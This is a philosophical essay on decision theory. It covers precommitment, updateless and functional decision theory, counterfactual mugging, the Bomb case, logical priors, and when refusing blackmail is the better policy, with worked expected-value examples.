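Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks it is rational to make up your mind to drink the toxin. He imagines a machine that ties you to a couch before midnight and releases the toxin into your mouth at eight. If the scholar would accept this as proof of your intention, using the machine would be well worth a bad night. Simply making up your mind to drink would get you the same money without the night on the couch, so he thinks that must be rational too.

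An opponent can agree that you should make up your mind to drink, if you can, and still say that drinking is irrational. On this view, it can be rational to make yourself irrational. You should try to convince yourself before midnight that you will have good reason to drink, even though this is false, because the belief is worth a million dollars. Gauthier attributes this position to an unnamed objector who, he says, might be Parfit. The objector argues that a way of deliberating that leads to irrational acts can benefit you, just as a false belief can.

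Gauthier rejects the comparison. Beliefs must be judged by whether they are true, however people arrive at them, but he sees no reason to judge acts by a similar standard, such as whether they have the best consequences from then on. In his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and those it makes possible. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. People who would drink can form the intention and collect the million, so they deliberate better than people who would not, and drinking is rational for them. He doesn't accuse his opponent of inconsistency, but he thinks it is a mistake to accept an account in which rational deliberation defeats its own purpose when another is available.

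The controversial step is inferring that an act is rational because a good way of deliberating leads to it. In a reply to an essay by Schmied, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that which act is rational and which decision procedure is rational are separate questions. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that their answers differ, though people naturally expect them to agree. He compares this to the conflict between utilitarians who judge each act by its consequences and those who judge the rules that people follow. If Easwaran is right, the traveller can have excellent reasons to be someone who pays and still have no reason to pay. Gauthier thinks this separation makes the standard account self-defeating.

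Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments like Gauthier's, as well as arguments about whether it is rational not to reconsider a plan. The latter are of little use to Omega's victim, who never made a plan.

Gauthier's argument doesn't easily apply to the unconscious traveller either. He holds that an agent may do something only if she could have intended to do it while doing what she has already done. You can't sincerely promise to pay while intending not to, so a traveller who sincerely promised to pay the driver should pay. But the unconscious traveller promised nothing, so Gauthier's account gives her no reason to pay.

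Gauthier also thinks an agent should not keep a commitment if keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. In one example, a farmer wants a neighbour's help with the harvest and can get it only by promising, unconditionally, to help in return. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer. Exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is 6.4. If the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without it. Gauthier once thought the farmer should keep the promise anyway, but by 1994 he thought the farmer should break it, because the farmer now knows that making it was a mistake.

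A farmer who accepts this can't sincerely make the unconditional promise, so he harvests alone and gets 5 when he could have expected 6.4. People who follow Gauthier's account do predictably worse than they need to. Gauthier admits that no account can make a person's life go best as judged from every point in time. He recovers some of the loss by letting people adopt general policies, so the farmer may keep an unlucky promise if a policy of keeping such promises has left him better off overall. Gauthier places similar limits on carrying out threats.

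If we extend Gauthier's test to Omega's victim, she should keep her $100 unless paying is part of a policy that has already benefited her in other ways. The rule of acting as if one had precommitted treats her the same as the hitchhiker and the person who drinks the toxin, although those two differ from her in ending up far better off than if they had committed themselves to nothing.

### Initial beliefs and the Bomb

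People often complain that an agent should act on her current beliefs, not her initial ones. Omega's victim knows that the coin landed tails, so why should she care what seemed reasonable before she knew? Meacham replies that this depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximising expected utility in the standard way, the complaint assumes what it is supposed to prove. If it means following his rule, she is already doing what is reasonable by her current beliefs. As for why anyone should accept the rule, he says we are justified in accepting it to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

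So it matters that one of its prescriptions strikes many people as absurd. The case, called Bomb, comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* gives a slightly altered version. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and you must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. Omega, who died long ago, predicted which box you would take if you saw a live bomb in the left-hand one. If it predicted that you would take the right-hand box, it put a bomb in the left. Otherwise it left that box empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You see a bomb in the left-hand box. If you take that box, you will burn slowly to death.

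Followers of FDT take the bomb, and so do followers of Meacham's rule, given ordinary views about how bad the outcomes are. Let c be the badness of cleaning up glitter and d the badness of burning to death. A policy of taking the right-hand box has an expected badness of almost exactly c, because Omega will nearly always have put a bomb in the other box, while a policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected badness of d/10²⁴. Ex ante, the left-hand policy is better unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning up glitter.

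According to the same essay, MacAskill regards the case as a knock-out blow to FDT, and Schwarz, who refereed the paper that proposed the theory, calls its recommendation "insane". Their reaction is understandable, because you can see the bomb, you can do nothing about Omega's mistake, and no one will ever predict your choices again. The hitchhiker at least got a rescue for her $1,000, but if you take the bomb, you die and the only benefit is avoiding some cleaning.

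Defenders answer that one should consider everyone who might face the boxes. Of a trillion trillion people who would take the left-hand box, about one burns to death. Of the same number who would take the right-hand box, nearly all have to clean. If that takes three hours each, they spend about four million trillion human lifetimes on it in total. This is a good reason to want to be someone who takes the left-hand box. It is much less clear that it gives the one person looking at a bomb a reason to take that box, since she has no evidence that the others exist.

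One reader of the essay offers her a different reason to take the left-hand box. If Omega predicts by simulating people, she may be the simulation, and taking that box would spare the real person the cleaning. MacAskill's original includes a simulation, but the revised version does not, and a prediction need not involve creating anyone. Even where this reasoning works, it does little to support the rule, because a forward-looking agent could accept it too.

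Other readers try to avoid the conclusion. One is sure that he would have precommitted to not dying, in which case the rule itself tells him to take the glitter. The essay answers that the harm can be made milder until precommitting to it looks worthwhile. Another reader, replying to Schmied, would give up a few hundred dollars to honor a commitment his past self would have made, but would not burn to death for it. A third points to uncertainty about which decision theory is correct, since wrongly taking the bomb is fatal, while wrongly taking one box in Newcomb's problem loses little.

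Meacham can't dismiss the intuition against taking the bomb, because he defends his rule by appealing to intuitions. He can only weigh that intuition against the ones about Eve and others who do badly under the standard theories. He acknowledges that his rule also has counterintuitive consequences, such as that an alcoholic should go to the bar.

### A theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes to stop calling it rational to take the bomb. He suggests that decision theory should study which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" studies how people should force their future selves to be irrational. He urges readers to make a general precommitment, which he calls "the great commitment". He compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like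 it in the morning. Someone who has made the great commitment takes the bomb because of a kind of loyalty to her past self.

This is close to the view Gauthier attributes to his objector, but Schmied's agent doesn't have to deceive herself. She can know all along that she is going to act irrationally. Gauthier would doubt that a rational person could sincerely intend to act that way. Schmied treats it as an empirical question whether people can keep the commitment when their lives are at stake.

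Dai objected in the comments that the proposal concedes too much. Dai would want to rule out a more elegant account of rationality, under which we should always do what is rational, before conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied answered that he doesn't think his framing ultimately works either, and offers it mainly to start conversations with sceptics. He also suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that winning people over this way would leave them more confused about the concept in the long run.

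The great commitment also seems too easy to escape. When a reader worried about locking in a bad commitment, Schmied replied that if it turned out to cover something crazy, you could just decide that you hadn't meant anything like that. But someone looking at a live bomb would want to decide the same thing. If she would excuse herself in that case, a good predictor will foresee it, and she loses the benefit of having committed.

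The great commitment can also come too late. Schmied's hitchhiker is thankful at the cash machine that he made the commitment before he went into the desert. A traveller who first hears of it in town has already been rescued, so binding herself to pay would only cost her $1,000. Another of Schmied's readers makes the general point that the commitment would lead people to disregard only what they learn after making it. Disregarding what they already know would look like a bad idea under their present decision theory.

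## Which earlier self, and what did it know?

Someone who makes a commitment relies on what she believes at the time. The hypothetical precommitment rule concerns a commitment that nobody made, so one can imagine her making it with any amount of knowledge. "Had she foreseen her situation" has at least three readings, and each leads to a different answer for Omega's victim. Her earlier self may have known for certain that she would end up in this situation, seen it as one possibility among others, or never thought of it, in which case someone now has to choose a policy on her behalf.

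| What the earlier self knew | Value of committing to pay | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The coin would land tails | −$100 | Refuse |
| Omega would toss a fair coin | $4,950 | Pay |
| Nothing about Omega | Depends on the prior someone supplies for her | No answer yet |

If she had known that the coin would land tails, a promise to pay could only have lost her $100. But a little doubt would have made the promise worth making. If she gave tails a probability of r, its expected value was (1 − r) × $10,000 − r × $100, which is positive as long as r is below about 0.99.

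The rule loses most of its purpose if the earlier self knew for certain what she would face. If she knew that she would find a live bomb in the left-hand box, she would bind herself to take the right-hand one, and if she knew that she would see a million dollars in a transparent box, she would bind herself to take both boxes. CDT and EDT recommend the same choices without the rule. Certain foresight can also be incoherent. If the driver in the desert never makes a mistake, the traveller can't be sure of reaching town while she is still free to bind herself not to pay, because binding herself would leave her in the desert.

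Defenders of the rule therefore mean the second reading, on which the earlier self foresees the game but not its outcome. Yet counterfactual mugging, as Nesov described it, fits the third reading better, since the victim hears of the game only after the toss. Demski (2024, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*) points out that anyone who applies updateless decision theory (UDT) to the case must first construct a prior. The story begins with a coin that has landed tails, and the theorist adds an earlier state of mind in which heads was just as likely. Newcomb's problem leaves less to construct, because a description of the agent's situation can serve as the prior. Demski thinks that getting from a story to a sensible prior is extremely important and deserves its own study.

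### When the imagined commitment happens

The obvious time to choose is just before the relevant evidence arrives. A reader of Schmied's essay suggests imagining that the agent committed herself at any time before the first experience that told her she would face the problem. This works well for the traveller, who at any time before the driver stopped would have bound herself to pay. It works less well for Omega's victim, who learned the rules and the result of the toss together, and so knew neither just before.

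So there may never have been a time when she knew the rules but not the result of the toss, as the imagined commitment requires. To get the usual answer, one has to start from her present beliefs and remove the result but keep the rules. Nobody has ever held the resulting set of beliefs, and it is unclear how much else to remove.

Going further back doesn't help. Suppose she grew up believing that people who bargain with spirits are damned, and would have counted Omega as a spirit. Her childhood self would have bound her to refuse because of beliefs she gave up long ago. Imagining a wiser and better-informed child instead would require deciding what the child knows, which can't include how the coin lands. If we go back to before her birth, it is unclear whether she would know arithmetic, let alone how likely she was to be born into a world with Omega.

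A more modest approach is to remove only the knowledge that distinguishes her from the person she would have been if the coin had landed heads. In Nesov's case, this is only the result of the toss. She still knows that she has met Omega, so she can ignore No-mega, who rewards people for refusing to pay Omega. An earlier self who had met neither would have to consider No-mega too, and might do better to refuse. The choice of earlier self can therefore reverse what she should do under the rule, even when everyone agrees that the coin was fair.

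### Whose beliefs and whose values

Meacham considers three ways to specify the initial credences in his formula. The most literal is to use the agent's first credences, but he finds this uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to choose them over, say, her last. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. A third option, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. The rule would then resemble ethical theories that define the right act as the one an ideal observer would favour.

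An agent's initial credences and her ur-priors can lead to different choices. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's initial credences already include what is in both boxes. If the million isn't there, she expects from the start to get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both, so even a follower of EDT who could bind herself would take both. Meacham doesn't count this against EDT, because the agent never expected one-boxing to make her rich. If the hypothetical precommitment rule uses her initial credences, she should also take both. Her ur-priors would presumably leave out the contents of the boxes, since nobody could know them without evidence. If she uses those ur-priors to evaluate policies evidentially, she should take one box.

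Objective Bayesians think there is only one reasonable set of ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians think reasonable people could start from different ones. On the subjective view, two people with the same evidence could face the same Omega and both follow the rule correctly, even though one pays and the other refuses. On the objective view, everyone should start from the same ur-priors. Meacham sketches an extension of his rule for that case, in which a single strategy assigns a policy to every possible agent, and each agent does her part in whichever such strategy scores best by her own utilities.

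The agent's values may also have changed, as when someone who once cared about everyone's happiness comes to care only about money. Neither of Meacham's formulas is quite satisfactory here. The first requires her to serve aims she no longer has. The second avoids this, but it no longer describes what she would have bound herself to do, because her earlier self would never have committed to pursuing money.

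A related question, discussed under Schmied's essay, is how much of her knowledge of her own values an agent should set aside. Some decision theorists think that in a very large universe, she has reason to help distant agents who reason as she does, because her helping is evidence that they help others in turn. One participant argued that if she set aside everything she had learned, she would have no particular reason to think her own values were common, and might give more weight to other people's. Schmied replied that she wouldn't know the universe was large either. He thought it made no sense for her to forget her values but remember what physicists had discovered.

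She may also be unsure what her values are. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) returns to updateless agents that have to learn what to value. He notes in the comments that a split of 50% rainbows and 50% puppies might mean that she cares about both, or that she cares about only one and doesn't know which. Suppose rainbows are much easier to produce. If she cares about both, she should produce rainbows, but if she cares about only one, Demski thinks the best thing for her is to get whichever she truly values. An agent that never discarded either possibility might treat the second case like the first, and keep producing rainbows after finding out that she had only ever wanted puppies.

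The rule must also specify whether other people would have known about the imagined commitment. Suppose the driver in the desert can't read faces, but gives a ride to anyone who shows him a signed promise to pay. The traveller has no pen, and he takes her anyway out of pity. Had she foreseen this, she would have brought a pen and signed. If the imagined commitment is one the driver could see, she should pay him. If it is as hidden from him as her real intentions were, making it would have gained her nothing, and she may keep her money. Meacham's formula gives the second answer, because this driver's decision didn't depend on her policy.

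### A coin that could not have landed heads

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov's sequel to his original post, replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and it asks for $100 because 8 is even. An odd digit would have counted as heads. Unlike the coin, which might have landed heads, the digit could never have been odd. Nesov still thinks the two cases are essentially the same, and he leans towards paying in both.

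His version requires Omega to work out what someone would do if a mathematical truth were false. Nesov pictures Omega finding the part of the agent's decision program that calculates the digit, replacing it with a different answer and running the rest. A commenter objected that there is no objective fact about what a person would do if the digit were different, any more than about what she would do if 1 were even, so the result would depend on how Omega altered the program. The commenter saw no such problem if Omega works out what she would do on being *told* that the digit was even, since it can run her program with that input. But she might calculate the digit herself, and if she does so correctly, she will find that what she was told is false.

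The forum user cousin_it (2012) gave an argument for paying in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*. Before anyone has calculated the millionth digit of pi, you would give odd and even equal chances. If you wrote a decision program then, you would want it to pay later, despite seeing a proof that the digit was even. But by that point, paying would be like paying someone because 2 + 2 = 4. A program that would never have reason to revise itself therefore seems to need a fixed "logical prior", which keeps giving weight to impossible worlds after the program has proved them impossible. cousin_it found this conclusion startling and asked whether it could be avoided.

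A commenter suggested that a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have bound herself to pay if 1 equals 1, because she would have worked out in advance that it does. On this view, the vantage point must limit what the earlier self could calculate as well as what she had observed. This is a problem for Whitcomb's ideal subject. If being ideal includes knowing all of mathematics, she would have known the digit from the beginning and bound herself to refuse.

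A trickster could also exploit an agent who pays. He could look up a digit first and offer the game only when he was going to win, which he couldn't do with a fair coin toss. Nesov answers that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. Another participant in the later discussion was happy to pay if Omega first tossed a real coin to decide whether to check for an odd digit or an even one. The puzzle then disappears because the game involves chance again.

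Even if the agent knows exactly what Omega would have done, she still needs a probability for the impossible outcome. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* (Garrabrant, 2016) gives an example in which this probability determines whether she should pay. Omega asks for $10 if the first digit of an enormous number, a tower of five 2s each raised to the power of the next, is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $9 to anyone who would have handed over the $10. The agent already knows that the digit is 2. If she imagines her ignorant self giving odd and even equal chances, a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But the first digits of very large numbers of this sort tend to follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common and an even digit has a probability of only 39.11%. Paying is then worth 0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10, or about $1.57, so Garrabrant concludes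 that she should pay.

To get this probability, she has to imagine not knowing the digit while still knowing Benford's law, because the digit is certainly even in the real world and certainly odd in the imaginary one. A commenter added that she should consider which other numbers Omega might have used. If it might have picked a digit of pi, for which odd and even are equally likely, the chance of an even digit goes up. By Garrabrant's figures, she should refuse if she thinks Omega had more than about a 76% chance of using pi.

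One might try to avoid these problems by having the agent set aside what she has observed but not what she has calculated. She would then pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit. An advantage is that thinking a problem through can never count as a mistake. But before she did the calculation, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay, and the rule is supposed to handle such cases. The line between observation and calculation is also hard to draw. A participant in cousin_it's discussion imagined a safe that hides some fact about the world, whose combination the agent can find only by solving a mathematical problem. Her ignorance of what is in the safe then feels exactly like ignorance of mathematics.

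### Possibilities she had not thought of

The earlier self could at least have wondered about the digits of pi, but other possibilities may never have occurred to her. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of such a possibility too late. They have in mind AI systems that might commit themselves before thinking carefully, but their example would apply to any agent.

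Alice is playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). Her opponent moves first, after perfectly predicting her policy. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. Against a normal opponent, Alice's best policy is to dare whatever she sees, because the opponent will foresee this and swerve. But some opponents are "crazy", meaning they dare whatever her policy is.

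Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is crazy. If Alice always dares, she expects −10p. If her policy is to swerve when she sees the opponent dare, both kinds of opponent will dare and she gets −1. She should therefore always dare if p is below 1/10, and be ready to swerve if it is above.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She decides always to dare, fully expecting the other driver to swerve, but the other driver dares. She then realises that some opponents might be crazy. If she is "closed-minded", she keeps to her original plan and may crash. Closed-mindedness can also leave her with no instructions if she discovers that the planned act is impossible.

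If she is "open-minded", she asks what prior she should have had at the beginning, given what she can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. For instance, if she thinks she should treat the two kinds of opponent as equally likely, p is 1/2. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

A forward-looking agent would swerve simply because the other driver has already dared. Alice is still updateless, so she doesn't treat what she saw as evidence about which kind of opponent she faces. It only made her think of a new possibility, and she gives that possibility the probability it should have had all along. If she decides that probability was 1 in 100, she will keep daring, even with a car coming straight at her.

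A normal opponent can take advantage of Alice's open mind. If it foresees that daring will make her think of crazy opponents and swerve, it will dare. She then gets −1 from an opponent that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues consider a version of their proposal in which she doesn't revise her plan if revising would let an opponent exploit her in this way. In that version, she crashes whenever the opponent really is crazy. They show that an agent can't in general both be immune to this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer to follow that policy and accept some exploitation.

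Their proposal also leaves open where the revised prior comes from, although Alice's life may depend on whether it is 1/2 or 1/100. Under a popular principle called reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If she used to think her opponent was twice as likely to be a man as a woman, and now thinks there is a 10% chance it is a machine, she should give 60% to a man and 30% to a woman. The principle doesn't determine what probability she should give the new possibility. Macé and colleagues also cite work by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson, who argue that the principle fails as a general norm because thinking of a new possibility can affect the relative probabilities of the old ones.

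Schmied remarks, without saying why, that open-minded updatelessness probably doesn't work. It does seem incomplete as a rule. In a comment on Demski's 2024 essay, one of the idea's three proposers explained that an agent could revise her prior either by becoming aware of new possibilities or by reflecting on how to set priors. But if reflection can change the prior, the prior she uses to judge policies depends on how far her philosophical thinking has got.

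### Learning which prior to use

A prior can also include too many possible worlds. Demski imagines that you started with a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where the lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like a forward-looking agent everywhere else. You find yourself on Earth, and Omega asks you for $100. Under UDT you should refuse if the lizards' rewards are large enough, even though you now know you will never meet a lizard. The lizards resemble No-mega, but Demski uses them to make a point about learning. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in must start with a broad prior, which will include many such strange worlds.

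LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, states the complaint that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". Dai's program did learn to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn, but its score for each prediction did not depend on what it would have predicted after different draws. Lizards and Omega both pay people for what they would do in other circumstances, and an updateless agent must keep counting such payments even after it discovers that its own circumstances are different.

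Demski illustrates the cost by having Omega return every week with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week. Judged by the prior, the hundredth $100 payment is as good a deal as the first, because each adds $4,950 to the value of the policy. But by then the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world she has known to be imaginary for nearly two years. Many people who would pay once will feel foolish long before that. Demski considers requiring the vantage point to move forward gradually, so that the agent eventually stops paying, though he doesn't fully endorse this.

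A defender of UDT can reply that the agent gives up money only when her prior gives her a good reason to. Demski answers that the reason is only as good as the prior, and that people are unsure which prior they ought to use and should be able to learn about that as they learn about other things. Meacham's second formula, for agents unsure what they initially believed, already allows something similar. Under that formula, Omega's victim should stop paying if she finds out that she was certain of tails from the start. Demski goes further, because he thinks the agent is unsure which beliefs deserve endorsement, and she could not settle that by looking up what she once believed.

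His later proposal, *Geometric UDT*, treats the choice of policy as a bargain. The agent divides her prior into hypotheses and calculates how well she would do under each if she updated in the ordinary way. She then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains over that baseline. The lizards lose their influence if, under the hypothesis that she lives on Earth, she gets nothing in return for pleasing them.

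Omega may lose its influence too. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so no bargain is better under both. But if Omega also offered the same game with heads and tails swapped, a policy of paying in both games would gain $9,900 however the coin landed. And if "Omega tosses a fair coin" counts as a single hypothesis, a policy of paying in the original game has an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent should pay. She therefore has to decide how finely to divide her prior into hypotheses, as well as which prior to use.

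### Choosing commitments now

You can avoid inventing an earlier self by using your present one. You could think now about predictors and blackmailers and decide which policies to bind yourself to, using the beliefs and values you actually have. Other people could then find out what you had decided.

This covers fewer cases than the rule does. Someone who has read that the 10,000th digit of pi is 8 has no reason to bind herself to pay Omega if that digit is even. A list of commitments will also leave out whatever its author didn't think of. Schmied's "great commitment" is meant to cover everything at once, but anyone who makes it still has to say whose beliefs and values determine which policies it would have been good to commit to.

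It is also hard to know when to stop thinking and commit. One of Schmied's readers was disturbed to find part of their mind trying to make the great commitment as they read about it, while another part screamed that doing so without thinking it through would be extremely stupid. Macé and colleagues note that the earlier an agent commits, the less time she has to think of reasons that would have changed her plan. But if she is still thinking when Omega tells her how the coin landed, it is too late to commit.

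## Being threatened

A blackmailer has learned a woman's secret that would cost her $1,000 if it became public. He can write to her demanding $100 for his silence, though doing so takes a little effort and carries a little risk. She is certain that he will publish the secret if she refuses and keep it if she pays. If she is a forward-looking agent, she will pay once the letter arrives, because she would rather lose $100 than $1,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he writes to her.

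If he expected her to refuse, he would leave her alone, since sending the letter would only leave him worse off. She would therefore have bound herself to refuse if she had had the chance before he decided whether to write. Under the hypothetical precommitment rule, she should refuse even though she never bound herself. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* uses a similar case to introduce its "great commitment". Because of such cases, the rule is known for recommending that people refuse blackmail.

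The small cost of the letter matters because, if writing cost him nothing, he might as well write to everyone, including people he expected to refuse.

### When refusing is the better policy

This blackmailer is a responsive threatener, meaning he threatens only if he expects the target to have a policy of giving in. Unresponsive threateners make threats whatever the target's policy is, perhaps out of spite or because they can't tell who will pay. Let r be the chance that the woman meets an unresponsive threatener, and s the chance that she meets a responsive one. Assume for now that responsive threateners never misjudge her.

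| Her policy | Loss if the threatener is unresponsive | Loss if the threatener is responsive | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $100 | $100 | 100(r + s) |
| Refuse | $1,000 | $0 | 1,000r |

Refusing is better if 1,000r is less than 100r + 100s, which simplifies to s > 9r. If r is 1% and s is 20%, a policy of refusing costs her $10 on average and a policy of paying costs $21, so she should refuse. If r is 5% and s is still 20%, refusing costs $50 and paying costs $25, so she should pay. Under the rule, then, she should refuse only when enough of the threats she might face depend on her policy.

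Alice's game of Chicken had the same structure, with the "crazy" drivers as unresponsive threateners. Her threshold of one crazy opponent in ten is equivalent to requiring that s be more than nine times r.

The threshold depends on how large the demand is compared with the harm. If the blackmailer asked for $500, she should refuse whenever s is greater than r. If he asked for $10, she should refuse only if s is more than 99 times r. This suggests that a clever blackmailer would ask for very little, but he may come back for more. If anyone who pays once ends up paying $100 three times, she should refuse when s is more than about 2.3 times r. A follower of CDT can take the later demands into account, because paying the first would cause them, but she can't take into account that a different policy might have spared her the first letter. There are also policies between always paying and always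 refusing, such as paying with a set probability low enough that it isn't worth writing to her.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version with higher stakes, in which the blackmailer writes a computer program that will publish a secret damaging to both her and her target. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the target can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that a payer always loses. An agent who follows FDT therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter, but would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, which must be a slip for 0.11%.) A blackmailer who makes mistakes is thus partly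 unresponsive, and when the harm is a thousand times the demand, even rare mistakes can make paying the better policy.

If the target can tell the two kinds of threatener apart, she can refuse the responsive ones and pay the others. But responsive threateners would then gain by pretending to be reckless or too stupid to predict her. So she has to apply the condition separately to each group of threateners she can't tell apart, and refuse those who seem reckless only if enough of them are pretending.

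It can also be unclear whether a threatener counts as responsive. A criminal who locks the files of everyone who opens an infected attachment knows nothing about individual victims, so one victim's policy makes no difference to whether he attacks her. But he would find other work if hardly anyone paid. If she considers only what her own policy causes, he is unresponsive and she should probably pay. Under FDT, she might also count the choices of other victims who reason exactly as she does, and if there are enough of them, he counts as responsive. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this makes an agent's choice depend on more than her own dispositions.

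### After the letter has arrived

A woman whose policy is to refuse should suspect that any letter she receives is from an unresponsive threatener. If responsive threateners never made mistakes, only an unresponsive one would have written to her. Suppose instead that they misjudge one refuser in a hundred, and that r is 1% and s is 20%, as before. She then has a 1% chance of receiving a letter from an unresponsive threatener and a 0.2% chance of receiving one from a responsive threatener who has misjudged her, so if a letter comes, there is about an 83% chance that the sender is unresponsive. Whichever kind he is, her policy has not prevented the threat, and he will publish the secret if she doesn't pay.

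She should still refuse under the rule, because it scores policies by the probabilities before the letter came. Refusing had an expected cost of $12 and paying $21, and the letter doesn't change those figures. Like Omega's victim, she gives up money because of something that could have happened but didn't. She accepts an extra $900 loss because a policy of refusing would probably have kept the blackmailer away.

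Schwarz finds this absurd. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. You are certain that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people, but not infallible. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because for you "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

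Schwarz's example isn't a clear counterexample, because the rule might also tell you to pay. If being ruined is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if a refuser's chance of getting the letter is less than a millionth of a payer's. Even an extremely reliable blackmailer could fail to meet that condition. But we can imagine one who meets it, and then the rule tells you to refuse while Schwarz thinks you should pay. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their answer from neutral premises.

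Schwarz also questions whether people who refuse do better. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count the people who never received one. Schwarz thinks it can make sense to count them, for example if an engineer wants to build an agent that does well over its whole lifetime. But he points out that the engineer could instead build a proud follower of CDT, who would rather be exposed than submit to a blackmailer. Refusing would then have the best consequences by the agent's own standards, and blackmailers would leave her alone.

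People seem to resist threats partly out of pride and anger, so this plausibly explains how refusing can be useful without the rule. But in the $100 case, her pride would have to be worth more than $900 to her, and she would refuse even if most threateners were unresponsive. The account also gives no guidance on what someone without such pride should do with the letter.

Another of Schwarz's objections applies to FDT but not to Meacham's version of the rule. An FDT agent evaluates refusing by imagining that her decision function returns "refuse" when she gets the letter. She concludes that she would then probably not have got it, and so would not be refusing anything. Schwarz thinks it is odd to judge an act by situations in which nobody performs it. Meacham's formula scores strategies instead, and someone can follow the strategy "refuse if a letter comes" without ever getting a letter.

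### Threats, warnings and offers

People often summarise the rule's advice as "refuse threats and accept good offers". Following this advice requires knowing which proposals are threats. Gauthier counts a proposal as a threat only if carrying it out would be bad for both the person who makes it and the target. In his example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and the first plans to stop contributing, knowing that the second needs the lane anyway. The second says he will let the lane fall into disrepair. This is a threat because he would be worse off doing that than maintaining the lane alone. By contrast, a farmer who says he won't help with his neighbour's harvest unless she helps with his isn't threatening her, because withholding his help wouldn't make him worse off.

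*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simpler example. Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. The harm is again ten times the demand, so Bob should refuse if responsive threateners are more than nine times as common as unresponsive ones.

A warning can contain much the same words as a threat. Anderson says in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that they differ in whether the danger exists independently of the speaker. If one man plans to beat up another for doing something, and a third person tells the victim about it, the third person has only reported the danger and may have done him a great favour. Someone who makes a threat creates the danger himself. This matters for the rule because ignoring warnings doesn't make the dangers go away. If an engineer tells you that your roof will collapse unless you spend $100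 on it, a policy of ignoring such statements won't prevent the collapse.

Offers are harder to separate from threats because the two have the same form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. A passer-by who refuses the robber is worse off than if he had left her alone, but a patient who refuses the drug is no worse off than if the company had never approached her. Philosophers call the situation used for such comparisons the baseline, and they disagree about what it should be.

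Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can be judged against what would normally have happened or against what the target is owed. The two baselines can give different answers, as Robert Nozick showed in 1969 with the example of a slave owner who beats his slave every day. One morning the owner says that he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr would go further and always let the recipient's preferences decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so cutting off those who don't pay their bills would then count as carrying out a threat.

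Even comparing a proposal with what people expected can make an offer look like a threat. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making them a poorer offer. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) uses this example to explain Harry Frankfurt's alternative, the "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with how people would fare without the proposer's contribution. Without the merchant, the customers wouldn't have the goods at all, so even his higher price is an offer.

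Blackmail is a hard case for accounts that judge a threat by comparing the threatened harm with what the person is owed. In *Coercion*, Kiener mentions a man who threatens to report a woman's crimes unless she joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, and she has no right to his silence, so reporting her would not give her less than he owes her. Some theorists therefore add that it is wrong to link a legitimate act to an unrelated demand.

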